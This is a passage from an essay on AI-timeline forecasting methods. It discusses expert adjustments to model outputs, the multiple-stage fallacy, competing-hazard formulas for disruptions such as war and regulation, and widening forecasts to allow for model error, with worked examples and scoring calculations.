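titotal's suspicion of the models proved justified, since the group itself later found a bug and an assumption it had not known it was making. But the alternative has a cost too. Someone choosing between a plan that takes two years and one that takes ten needs some idea of how likely AGI is within two years, even if she never writes a number down.

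### What happened when other fields adjusted their formulas

Psychologists have argued about whether to adjust a formula's output by judgement since at least 1954, when Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl generally favoured formulas, but he described a case in which anyone should overrule one. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then you learn that he has just broken his leg. The formula has no variable for broken legs because they are so rare.

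A broken leg is an unusually good reason to overrule a formula that predicts someone will go to the cinema, because nobody disputes the injury and it is nearly certain to keep them home. But people tend to find such exceptions too often. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that when clinicians are free to overrule statistical predictions, they introduce more errors than they correct.

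*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 studies that compared experts' judgement with a formula or another fixed procedure for making predictions about health and behaviour. The mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the mechanical method was substantially better in 33–47% of the studies and the experts in 6–16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. More experienced experts did not close the gap. The experts did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview with the person concerned, which is a little worrying for AI forecasters who rely on private conversations with people at the laboratories.

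These studies compare experts with formulas, which is not quite the same as letting an expert correct a formula's output. The closest evidence on corrections comes from businesses. Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. In each company, software predicted demand for a product and a planner could then change the figure, for example because of a coming promotion. Comparing both figures with actual demand showed whether the planner's change had improved the forecast.

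In three of the four companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help most, and small ones often made the forecast worse, probably because planners need a definite piece of news to make a large change but can make a small one when the figure looks slightly off. Planners who lowered a forecast were much more likely to improve it than planners who raised one. Upward changes also went in the wrong direction more often, probably because people at a company like to expect good sales.

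On this evidence, Kokotajlo's one-month adjustment in August 2026 was hardly worth making, because the middle 80% of the forecast covers more than three years. Lifland's adjustment of a year and a half was more substantial. However, the part of it that allowed for possible mistakes in the model was not based on any specific news, and neither a shortage of data nor the automation of chip production is as clear-cut as a broken leg. Forecasters can describe how each of these factors would change the pace of AI, but they don't know by how much.

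It is harder to say which direction of adjustment an AI forecaster should distrust. A forecaster who fears AI may want the dates to be late, while one whose reputation rests on an early date may want it confirmed. Lifland has at least adjusted model outputs in both directions.

The comparison with AI timelines can't go much further, because a demand planner forecasts the same products repeatedly and soon finds out what people bought. If she always expects too much from promotions, she can notice and stop. An AI forecaster may revise her date for an AC every few months, but every revision concerns the same event, which hasn't happened yet. Her revisions can therefore all share the same mistake, with no outcome in between to correct it.

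The formulas in the psychological studies were strong largely because researchers could check them against known outcomes. They could test a formula for predicting college grades, for example, on thousands of students whose grades they knew. Nobody can check the AI Futures Model this way, because there are no past Automated Coders to compare its forecasts with. So the research gives forecasters good reason to distrust their own adjustments, but it doesn't show that a timeline model's unadjusted output is as reliable as that of a tested formula.

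### Keeping a record

Forecasters should publish the model's output next to their final forecast, and write down the size and direction of each adjustment and the reason for it, so that they can learn from outcomes later even if they can't yet. Lifland has published the list of adjustments he considered. The entries below are invented examples.

| Entry | Change to the median | When to drop it |
|---|---|---|
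| Model output: June 2030 | | |
| Shortage of training data | 8 months later | The model gains a variable for data |
| Possible recession | 4 months later | The simulation includes recessions |
| Undiscovered mistakes | 6 months later | Shrink it as people test the model |
| Final forecast: December 2031 | 18 months later | |

A reader who thinks data will be plentiful can subtract the eight months added for a data shortage and keep the rest of the forecast. If the forecast gave only a final date, she would have to accept or reject all of it. Adding up the months is approximate, since a recession would probably change how much a data shortage mattered, but it is precise enough for guesses of this size.

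The record should cover probabilities as well as the median, because an adjustment can change the range without moving the median. Halstead's adjustment shows why this is useful. He thought the model was too confident in giving a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, so he lowered these to 60% and 80%. His figures match a weighted average, with 80% of the weight on the model and 20% on a much more sceptical view that gives a 20% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2035. Stating the adjustment this way lets readers argue about whether the sceptical view deserves a fifth of the weight.

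Both of Halstead's figures for 2030 can eventually be given a Brier score. If an AC exists by then, the model will score 0.09 and Halstead 0.16, so his adjustment will have worsened the forecast by 0.07. If no AC exists, the model will score 0.49 and Halstead 0.36, an improvement of 0.13. His adjustment therefore has a better expected score than the model if the true chance is below 65%. One event can't show whether he is good at adjusting, but a few dozen such pairs, many of them about smaller, earlier events, would begin to.

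A dated record also preserves details that are easy to lose. The AI Futures Project wrote in April 2026 that Lifland's AC median had moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, but the December post had put it in mid-2032. He may have changed his mind, or someone may have rounded a number. The half-year difference matters little here, but it is a third of his whole adjustment.

### Counting a factor twice

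The easiest mistake when adjusting a forecast by judgement is to correct for something the model already includes. A trend reflects everything that slowed progress while it was being measured. If programmers waste time checking unreliable AI code, for example, the measured uplift is already lower because of it. In August 2026, Halstead considered whether poor reasoning and alignment in AI systems would delay the AC. He wrote that these problems should already be part of the uplift trend, and would justify a later date only if they became a tighter bottleneck than before.

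Factors can also enter a forecast through the forecaster's choice of inputs. Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time already reflected his respect for more cautious colleagues. He then moved the model's date a month earlier. If he had moved it later because those colleagues had later dates, he would have deferred to them twice.

A change to a model can make an earlier adjustment unnecessary. When the group began simulating training runs, progress after the AC became somewhat slower in the model, so anyone who had been adjusting for training runs by hand would have had to stop to avoid counting them twice.

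Readers can make the same mistake when a forecaster doesn't explain what her forecast includes. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of a milestone by 2030, and the forecaster believes there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that would rule it out. She multiplies 60% by 0.8 and publishes 48%. A reader who agrees about the slowdown but doesn't know she has allowed for it multiplies by 0.8 again and gets 38%. The AI Futures Project's readers could have made this mistake until the group stated what its forecast was conditional on.

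Forecasters can also become too confident by counting the same evidence twice. Kokotajlo narrowed his range slightly because methods based on uplift, revenue and time horizon all gave him nearly the same date for an AC, but he had chosen the inputs for all three himself. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its forecasters might have unconsciously chosen inputs that favoured their existing views. They had tried not to look at the results while choosing, except for Lifland, who had seen those of the simple uplift model. The three methods also share the rest of the AI Futures Model, including its projection of computing power. If that projection is too high, all three dates will be too early and could still agree with each other.

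## Putting wars, regulation and other disruptions into the model

When Lifland used his judgement to allow for wars and recessions, readers couldn't see how many months he had added for each. A forecaster can instead include each disruption in the model with its own probability. Each probability may be little better than a guess, but other people can see it, dispute it, and recalculate the forecast with a different one.

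Disruptions matter most in long forecasts. An event that happens once a century on average has about an 18% chance of happening in the next twenty years. With five such independent events, the chance of at least one is 63%. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) used this calculation to explain why a twenty-year AI forecast should not ignore disruptions. Over three years, the chance of at least one would be only about 14%.

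### Ten steps to transformative AGI

Ari Allyn-Feuer, who ran AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, wrote their paper for a contest held by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The contest defined AGI as AI that could do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called this transformative AGI and set the cost limit at $25 an hour. The judges' probabilities for 2043 ranged from about 10% to 45%.

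Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed ten things that had to go right, estimated the chance of each assuming the earlier ones had gone right, and multiplied the estimates. They did the same for 2100.

| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 85% |
| A way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | No longer an obstacle |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
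| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 90% |
| Massive growth in chips and power | 46% | 99% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 90% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 90% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by depression | 95% | 98% |
| All ten | 0.4% | 41% |

The last five steps are disruptions. For 2043, they multiply the probability from the technical steps by 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.38. The technical steps alone already give only about 1.06%, and the disruptions lower that to about 0.4%.

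The war estimate has the most evidence behind it. In 2021, six superforecasters put the chance of a deadly conflict between China and Taiwan within five years at 14%, which becomes 36% over fifteen years if the risk stays constant. Polls of international relations scholars could imply as much as 71%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders settled on a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042, partly because they expected progress towards AGI to make war more likely. They gave such a war a 75% chance of delaying transformative AGI past the deadline, so they reduced their forecast by 30% (40% × 75%).

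They counted one depression in about 200 years that had clearly slowed technology, which gave roughly a 10% chance of another over the next twenty. They assumed that half of depressions would cause a long enough delay. Natural and engineered pandemics each lowered the estimate by 5%. They guessed the figures for regulation and for AI-caused delay, in which early AGIs slow further progress or advise people to slow it.

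Separate numbers made the forecast easier to correct, because a reader could change one of them, which she couldn't do with a single overall judgement. One critic pointed out online that an earlier step requires chip production to grow massively, which would probably make the world depend less on Taiwan. The pair accepted that they might have relied too much on where factories are today. Halving the risk from war for this reason, from 30% to 15%, raises the total from 0.40% to 0.49%.

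### The technical steps in late 2026

Most of the pair's scepticism was about technology, and some of it now looks dated. In 2023 they thought GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, had little ability to plan, reflect or search. By early 2026 METR was finding that AI models could complete, with 50% reliability, software tasks that take people more than ten hours, so the pair's 60% estimate for algorithms looks low.

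They doubted that AI could learn quickly because many skills require feedback from the real world, which is slow and expensive to collect. Their main example was self-driving cars, which they contrasted with chess and Go, where a computer can play millions of games against itself and see at once who won. Programming and mathematics have turned out more like chess, since a computer can often run a program's tests or check a formal proof in seconds. The doubt is still reasonable for jobs such as nursing, where mistakes hurt people and results take time.

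The 16% for running costs depended partly on an estimate that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. AI now does hours of skilled programming on far less computing power than that, so at least some valuable work needs much less than simulating a brain would.

Money also looks less scarce now. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought it might be "wildly difficult" for one company to raise $100 billion for such a speculative project. Several technology companies now each invest more than that in a year, much of it in data centres. But this has a limited effect on the estimate for the chips and power step, because they spread their probability evenly over seven levels of need, from under 100,000 silicon wafers to over a billion. They gave a 34% chance of success at the middle level, which requires ten million wafers and 100 one-gigawatt power plants. Raising that chance to 80% lifts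 the estimate for the whole step only from 46% to about 52%.

Robots that can do most manual work cheaply still don't exist, and that step looks about as uncertain as before.

None of this refutes a forecast about 2043. An Automated Coder would not meet the pair's definition, and neither would an AI as intelligent as a human in every way but too expensive to use widely. An Automated Coder would need much less growth in chips and power, and a forecast for one could leave out robots.

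### The multiple-stage fallacy

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky warned against multiplying probabilities across long lists of steps. His example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages that Trump needed to survive and given each a 50% chance. After Trump had survived four, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of the nomination, but prediction markets gave 74%.

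Yudkowsky thought Silver had probably pictured the later stages as if Trump were still the weak candidate he appeared to be in 2015. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than that. Even people who know they should assume the earlier successes find it hard to adjust their estimates enough when those successes are only imagined.

AI forecasts are prone to the same error. Heavy regulation would slow down research and chip production, so futures in which all the technical steps succeed are more likely to have light regulation. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders adjusted in the opposite direction because they expected capable AI to alarm governments. Both effects are plausible, and nobody knows which is larger. Epoch AI found a similar problem in an older model forecasting when scientists could simulate a whole human brain. The model sampled the dates for brain scanning and neuroscience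 independently, although better scanning would probably speed up neuroscience.

Overlap between disruptions can matter as much. Suppose war and regulation each have a 30% chance of causing a fatal delay. If they are independent, the chance that neither causes one is 49%. That chance rises to 70% if regulation causes such a delay only when war does too, and falls to 40% if the two never coincide.

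Lists of steps can also leave out other routes to the same result. All five of the paper's disruptions delay AGI, but a war could also persuade a government to fund a crash programme. If events like that had a 3% chance of producing transformative AGI by 2043 in futures that were not otherwise on track, the total would rise from 0.4% to about 3.4%. The pair agreed in an online discussion that they had not given such events an explicit probability, and that doing so would produce much higher numbers.

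Yudkowsky also observed that people avoid probabilities close to 100%, and these small errors compound when the probabilities are multiplied. Ten steps at 95% each have a combined probability of 60%, compared with 35% for ten steps at 90%. If each of the paper's five disruptions were half as likely as stated, together they would reduce the technical forecast to 64% of its original value instead of 38%.

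Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated much of this in their paper. They replied that their steps were general enough to cover many routes, and that their only firm technical assumption was that AGI would run on ordinary semiconductor chips. They also said that some of their figures would have been quite different if they had not assumed that the earlier steps had happened. They meant their 41% estimate for 2100 to test whether the method always gives tiny answers. It doesn't, but its answer for 2043 may still be too low.

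In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, the blogger jefftk (2016) defended multiplying the probabilities of successive stages, after Yudkowsky had ridiculed his estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. He conceded that it is hard to properly imagine the earlier stages having succeeded, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously. But he pointed out that businesses successfully estimate sales by multiplying the share of customers who complete each stage of a purchase. A commenter on his Facebook post about the dispute recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament team, used the method all the time.

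Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps is valid in itself. A business does it well because it has watched thousands of customers go through every stage. Forecasters have no record of a civilization developing AGI, so errors in their estimates for individual steps go uncorrected, and most of the likely errors make the final probability too low.

### Letting disruptions race the milestone

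Multiplying by the chance of no disruption can also count events that come too late to delay the milestone, such as a war that breaks out after it has arrived. This hardly affected Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate, because they expected transformative AGI to come near the end of their twenty years if it came at all. It matters more in a forecast where the milestone could arrive at any time.

The competing-hazards method models whether the milestone or the disruption comes first. Let a be the arrival rate of the milestone and h the rate of events that halt progress for good. An arrival rate of 0.35 a year means that, if nothing has happened yet, the chance of arrival in the next day is 0.35 / 365. The chance over a whole year is about 30%.

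The chance that neither event has happened after s years is e^(−(a+h)s). Multiplying this by a gives the rate at which the milestone arrives first at that moment, and adding up all the moments between now and year t gives

chance of arrival before a halt within t years = a/(a+h) × (1 − e^(−(a+h)t)).

The part in brackets is the chance that either event happens within t years, and the fraction in front is the chance that the milestone comes first. With a = 0.35, h = 0.10 and t = 3, there is a 74% chance that either event happens within three years and a 78% chance that the milestone comes first, which gives a 58% chance of reaching the milestone before a halt. Without any risk of a halt, it would be 65%. Multiplying that 65% by the 74% chance of no halt in three years would give 48%, which is too low because it also excludes futures in which the halt comes after the milestone.

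A forecaster with several kinds of halt can add their rates together. Using rates also lets her adapt an estimate made for a different period. If the paper's disruptions were spread evenly over twenty years, a 38% chance of escaping them all would correspond to a combined rate of about 4.9% a year. With the same arrival rate of 0.35, that lowers the three-year forecast from 65% to 61%. Multiplying the 65% by the unadjusted 38% would give 25%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advised readers who expected AGI within five or ten years to lower the risk estimates substantially.

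Most disruptions would slow AI down without stopping it. Suppose slowdowns begin at rate s and change the arrival rate from a to b. Then

chance of arrival within t years = 1 − e^(−(a+s)t) − s/(a+s−b) × (e^(−bt) − e^(−(a+s)t)).

The first subtraction removes futures with neither a slowdown nor the milestone, and the second removes futures in which a slowdown has begun but the milestone hasn't arrived. If b is zero, the slowdown is a permanent halt and the formula gives the same answer as before. The formula also works for events that speed AI up, such as a race between governments. In each row below, the event begins at a rate of 0.10 a year and the milestone's original arrival rate is 0.35.

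| Event | Milestone within 3 years | Milestone within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 97% |
| Race that raises the arrival rate to 0.50 | 67% | 98% |
| Slowdown that halves the arrival rate | 62% | 93% |
| Permanent halt | 58% | 77% |

A slowdown has little effect on the three-year forecast because it often starts late, or after the milestone has already arrived.

Constant rates are a simplification. In a trend-based model, the milestone becomes more likely each month as AI approaches it, and governments probably become more likely to intervene too. A simulation can include both effects by drawing an arrival date and then a disruption date for each simulated future, with a higher risk of disruption once AI has passed an alarming level. If the disruption comes first, the simulation adds a delay of random length. Futures with fast AI progress would then have more slowdowns than those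 with slow progress, which a single average rate can't reproduce.

### Where the rates could come from

For disruptions such as wars and pandemics, a forecaster can use historical frequencies or published forecasts, although neither is very precise. One depression in 200 years suggests a rate of 0.5% a year, but a 90% confidence interval runs from about 0.03% to 2.4%. Over twenty years, that range implies a 0.5% to 38% chance of at least one depression.

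The chance of restrictions on AI is harder to estimate, because the obvious comparisons are with other technologies that people restrained. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed biological weapons, nuclear power, human cloning, inheritable edits to human genes, and genetic tests sold directly to American consumers between 2013 and 2017. Another well-known example is recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. These examples show that societies sometimes give up a technology they could have, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

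Estimating a rate of restriction also requires counting the technologies that nobody restricted. Suppose there were five restrictions among 50 important technologies, each observed for 30 years. That is five in 1,500 technology-years, or 0.3% a year. If only ten of those technologies caused serious public alarm, and we count only the ten years after each alarm, the same five restrictions give a rate of 5% a year. The second rate is fifteen times the first, and AI could reasonably be compared with either group.

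The cases also differ in how much delay they caused. In July 1974 a group of American biologists asked their colleagues to suspend some recombinant DNA experiments. A conference at Asilomar replaced the moratorium with safety rules the following February, and by 1978 scientists had made human insulin in bacteria. Someone who had foreseen the moratorium would have had little reason to change a ten-year forecast. By contrast, American orders for nuclear reactors collapsed in the 1970s and did not recover for decades. Safety rules contributed to the collapse, but so did rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand, and France kept building reactors.

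Human reproductive cloning has remained off limits in many countries, but few companies stood to make much money from it. AI is far more valuable commercially, and armies want it too, so a restriction would face much stronger opposition. Biological weapons also had military value, and the Soviet Union secretly continued a large programme after signing the treaty that banned them. Large data centres are easier to find than a hidden laboratory, though. The AI companies' own pauses in 2026 are closer comparisons, but they lasted only weeks.

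These cases can help a forecaster choose how long a delay to simulate, since restrictions have lasted anywhere from months to decades. They don't show whether the risk of a long AI moratorium is 1% or 10% a year.

### When an invented number is worse than none

A rough estimate of a rate does little harm if the forecast hardly depends on it. In the example with an arrival rate of 0.35, raising the halt rate from 5% to 20% a year lowers the three-year forecast from 61% to 51% and the ten-year forecast from 86% to 63%. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters openly test influential models this way, changing the assumptions to see how much the results move.

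If an invented number for a disruption such as a war would largely determine the result, and no evidence can narrow that number down, the forecaster would do better to leave it out and make her forecast conditional on no such disruption happening.

Invented numbers also mislead when they all shift the forecast in the same direction. A forecaster who can think of five ways AI could be delayed should spend as long looking for events that would bring it forward. If she can't estimate those, including only the delays may make her forecast worse than including neither.

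A table can make a guess look as solid as an evidence-based estimate. In the paper's list, regulation and war both leave 70%, although the war figure was based on dozens of published forecasts and the regulation figure was a guess. A forecaster can prevent this confusion by stating the basis of each number beside it.

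## Widening the forecast to allow for a wrong model

A forecaster will leave something off her list of disruptions, however long she makes it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, for example, gave no explicit probability to a government crash programme in their ten steps. Some omissions can't go on any list, such as an undiscovered bug in the model's code. If the modeller knew about the bug, she would fix it rather than add a variable for it.

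A forecaster can set aside some probability for her model being wrong in a way she can't specify, and spread it over a wider range of outcomes than the model does. She then doesn't have to name every factor the model leaves out.

### The formula for model error

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how to allow for a wrong model when estimating the risk of catastrophes such as asteroid impacts. Suppose a scientific report gives the chance of a catastrophe as one in a billion. That figure assumes the report's argument is sound, but the chance that the argument has a hidden flaw is probably far higher than one in a billion.

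Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument is sound. X can happen with a sound argument or with an unsound one, and never with both, so P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A). The chance that two things are both true is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. Therefore

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

The law of total probability applies here too, with a flaw in the argument in place of a slowdown. The report gives only P(X | A). If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe would have a one in a thousand chance in that case, the total probability is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the case where the argument is flawed.

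Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often scientific arguments fail. One estimate is that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. This is a lower bound on the share of flawed papers, since journals don't retract all of them. Ord and colleagues also split the soundness of an argument into three parts: the background theory, the model and the calculations. For an AI forecast, the theory might be that more computing power and research keep producing more capable systems, the model might be that coding uplift doubles at a steady pace, and the calculations might be the simulation code. A forecaster who is 90% sure of each part, given the earlier ones, should be only 73% sure that all three are right.

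The correction matters most for extreme probabilities. If the model has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the correction might change 10% to 10.001%. But an AI forecaster's model is much more likely than that to be wrong. Suppose her model gives a 60% chance of a milestone by 2030, and she would say 20% without it. If she is 73% sure the model is right, her forecast falls to 49%.

### What to believe if the model is wrong

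P(X | not A) is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because a forecaster who learns that the model is wrong still doesn't know what to replace it with. The forecaster needs an estimate that doesn't depend on the model. One candidate is the outside view, which uses how often similar things have happened and ignores the details of the case.

The simplest version is Laplace's rule of succession. Suppose something has had n chances to happen and hasn't happened yet. If every success rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely at the start, the chance of success on the next try is 1/(n + 2). *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, applied this rule to AGI, counting each year since AI research began in 1956 as one chance. By 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance of success in the next year was 1/66. The chance of another 16 failures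 was 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which cancels to 65/81, or about 80%. That leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

The trouble is that the same rule, applied in 1956, would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. Its results also depend on an arbitrary choice of time unit, since counting months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99%.

Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a much lower starting chance, 1/N. In his preferred version, the chance for the next year falls to 1/(N + n) after n years of failure, so the chance of success within the next m years is

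m / (N + n + m − 1).

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule. With N at 300, the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 is 16/379, or 4.2%. He called the results semi-informative priors because he chose N using common sense and comparisons with four other kinds of achievement, known as reference classes.

| Reference class | Evidence | Chance in the first year | Implied chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
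| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Eleven successes, which took a median of 75 years | 1/300, or 1/50 if optimistic | 4%, or 12% |
| All the transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Of about ten, he expected less than half of one per decade | Below 1/100 | Below 9% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in history | Below 1/130 | Below 8% |
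| Famous mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 open conjectures solved each year | About 1/170 | 6% |

The conjectures have the best data, but Davidson considered them the least informative because solving a conjecture is so unlike building AGI. He thought the first class was the most relevant, but it is consistent with any figure from 4% to 12%, even if its disputable list of eleven successes is accepted.

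Measuring effort by researchers' working years instead raised his central estimate to 8%, and measuring it by growth in computing power raised it to 15%, because he expected both to increase quickly. He gave a 30% weight to each of the three measures and 10% to the possibility that AGI can't be built. The result was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave between 1% and 18% by 2036.

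A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the method useless, arguing that a "first trial" of building AGI has no clear meaning and so can't be given a sensible probability. Davidson had already replied to this kind of objection. He said the trials need not be real, because the method amounts to a distribution over how much total effort AGI will take, and he thought other distributions with similar inputs would give similar answers. A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* made the useful suggestion of checking whether the same starting chance also works for mind reading, extreme life extension or accurate ten-year forecasting. The second row of the table is a rough version of that check.

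A bigger problem for a forecaster in 2026 is that the method ignores so much. With N at 300 and effort measured in years, all the progress since 2020 counts only as six more failures, which lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 2.6%. Davidson knowingly left out evidence about how close AGI is, and he offered his result as a starting point for people to update. But someone who finds a mistake in her model of coding uplift still knows what today's AI can do. She should go back to what she would have believed without that model, which probably isn't what she would have believed in 1956.

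### Learning from other forecasters

Other people's forecasts can also supply the second term. In its review of models up to 2022, Epoch AI asked its staff how much they trusted each one. One person gave 42% of the weight, and another gave 83%, to Bio Anchors, a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that estimates how much computing power AGI will need by comparing it with brains and evolution. Applying their weights to the models' outputs gives about a 26% chance of transformative AI by 2050 for the first person and 41% for the second.

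Disagreement among experts is a reason for a wide forecast. If well-informed people look at much the same evidence and predict very different dates, a forecaster with a narrow range has to believe that most of them are mistaken. The experts' knowledge also comes from different fields, so she probably can't check all their reasons. She could average their distributions, many of which are already wide.

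Some people accept this and still think we should prepare mainly for early dates, when there would be less time to make AI safe and the systems would be more like today's. Others point out that slow projects keep most of their value under a wide forecast. A five-year project with a 20% chance of being overtaken by transformative AI before it pays off keeps 80% of its expected value, other things being equal. Zvi wants plans that work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027. People can disagree about what to do even if they agree on every probability.

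Averaging hides disagreement if everyone does it. Suppose ten forecasters each move most of the way towards the group's average before publishing. Their forecasts will look like ten independent opinions in close agreement, and the next person to average them will become too confident. A forecaster who defers to others should also publish her original forecast.

When several independent arguments support the same date, they are less likely to all be unsound than any one of them is. If two independent arguments each have a 30% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are is 9%. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues used several simple methods to forecast when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Extending the trend in AI's research taste gave July or September 2027, trends in Anthropic's automation of its own work gave late 2027, and self-reported uplift gave mid-2028. The agreement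 is reassuring, but several of these methods rely on data from one company, so they aren't independent.

### What widening costs

The surprise that led to those new dates shows how widening a forecast can help. Even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive August distribution had assigned a probability of less than 4% to the 1.7-fold acceleration that METR's estimates implied in November.

Suppose a forecaster had used a model that put the probability of such an acceleration at 4%. If she had thought there was a 30% chance that the model was wrong, and a 20% chance of the acceleration in that case, her forecast would have been 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 8.8%.

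| Forecast | Penalty if the acceleration happens | Penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Model output, 4% | 3.22 | 0.04 |
| Widened, 8.8% | 2.43 | 0.09 |

Widening improves the score by 0.79 if the acceleration happens and worsens it by 0.05 if it doesn't, so the wider forecast has the better expected score whenever the true chance of acceleration is above about 6%. Even after the event, METR's estimate is uncertain, and the real figure could be below 1.7. But anyone who thinks there is more than about a 6% chance that it reached 1.7 should still expect the wider forecast to score better.

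Helpful values such as 30% and 20% are easy to choose once the answer is known. A forecaster who widens every forecast this way will often do so needlessly. On average, widening worsens her score by 0.018 if the true chance was 4% and improves it by 0.117 if the true chance was 20%. The gain from one needed widening therefore offsets the loss from between six and seven needless ones.

Widening can raise a forecaster's logarithmic penalty by only a limited amount, however wrong her alternative to the model is. If she puts a 30% weight on the model being wrong, every outcome keeps at least 70% of the probability the model gave it, so the penalty can rise by at most −ln(0.7), or 0.36. The limit is 0.11 for a 10% weight and 0.69 for a 50% weight. This also supports averaging two experts' forecasts, because an equal mixture can never score more than 0.69 worse than the better of the two. The possible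 gain from widening has no limit, because it can replace an infinite penalty with a finite one.

Widening hurts a forecaster's score mostly when her model is good. Suppose the model gives a 40% chance to the year the milestone arrives, and the alternative gives that year 10%. Widening lowers her probability to 31% and raises her penalty from 0.92 to 1.17. Many such losses would show that she distrusts her model too much.

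Widening is also open to abuse. A forecaster can give almost any claim a probability of a few per cent because the arguments against it might be wrong, even if nobody has found evidence for it. Readers have little basis for disputing a 30% allowance for unknown mistakes, whereas they could dispute an estimated risk of war by studying wars. A forecaster can limit the problem by choosing the weight and the alternative distribution before she sees the results, and by applying them whether or not she welcomes the outcome.

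### Which way unknown factors push

Forecasters often assume that whatever they have left out will cause delay. Lifland's allowance for undiscovered mistakes, for example, made his dates later.

One reason to expect delay is the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their projects will take. Suppose a project has five steps, done one after another, and each has a 60% chance of taking one month and a 40% chance of taking three. Someone who assumes the most likely duration for each step will plan for five months. But the project has only an 8% chance of finishing that quickly, and on average it will take nine months. Anyone who writes a step-by-step story of how AI will develop can make this mistake. Forecasts based on a trend are less prone to it because the trend already reflects past setbacks.

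A trend can still depend on advantages that run out. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022. This growth was possible partly because factories already made huge numbers of graphics chips for video games and vast amounts of text were already digital. Growth may slow once those advantages are used up.

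Test scores may also overstate what AI can do at work. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from inside OpenAI and Google. The length of real tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. In an earlier essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculated that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He also admitted that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be making the same mistake.

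Bio Anchors is the best-known case of such an underestimate. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that this 2020 model was right about most of what its critics attacked, including the importance of computing power, but that its forecast, centred on the 2050s, now looks about twenty years too late. A forecaster who distrusted the model and added a few years for unknown obstacles would have made the forecast less accurate.

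New methods can speed up AI progress without warning. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) describes how training models to reason produced large gains in 2025, mostly without larger training runs. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 10% to about 25% in under a year. A forecasting model that tracked only the size of training runs would have missed much of this progress.

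AI can also speed up its own development by more than forecasters expect. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. The AI Futures Model already had variables for AI's help with research, but that help was larger than expected.

Forecast errors have also changed direction within months. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research lowered his chance of fully automated AI research before 2028 because progress that year had not been unusually fast. In 2026 he was too cautious twice. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains that he had expected AI's time horizon to be about four times longer on software tasks with easily checked results than on METR's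 tests, but it now seemed to be about twenty times longer. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says Greenblatt had also expected AI to speed up progress that year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3.

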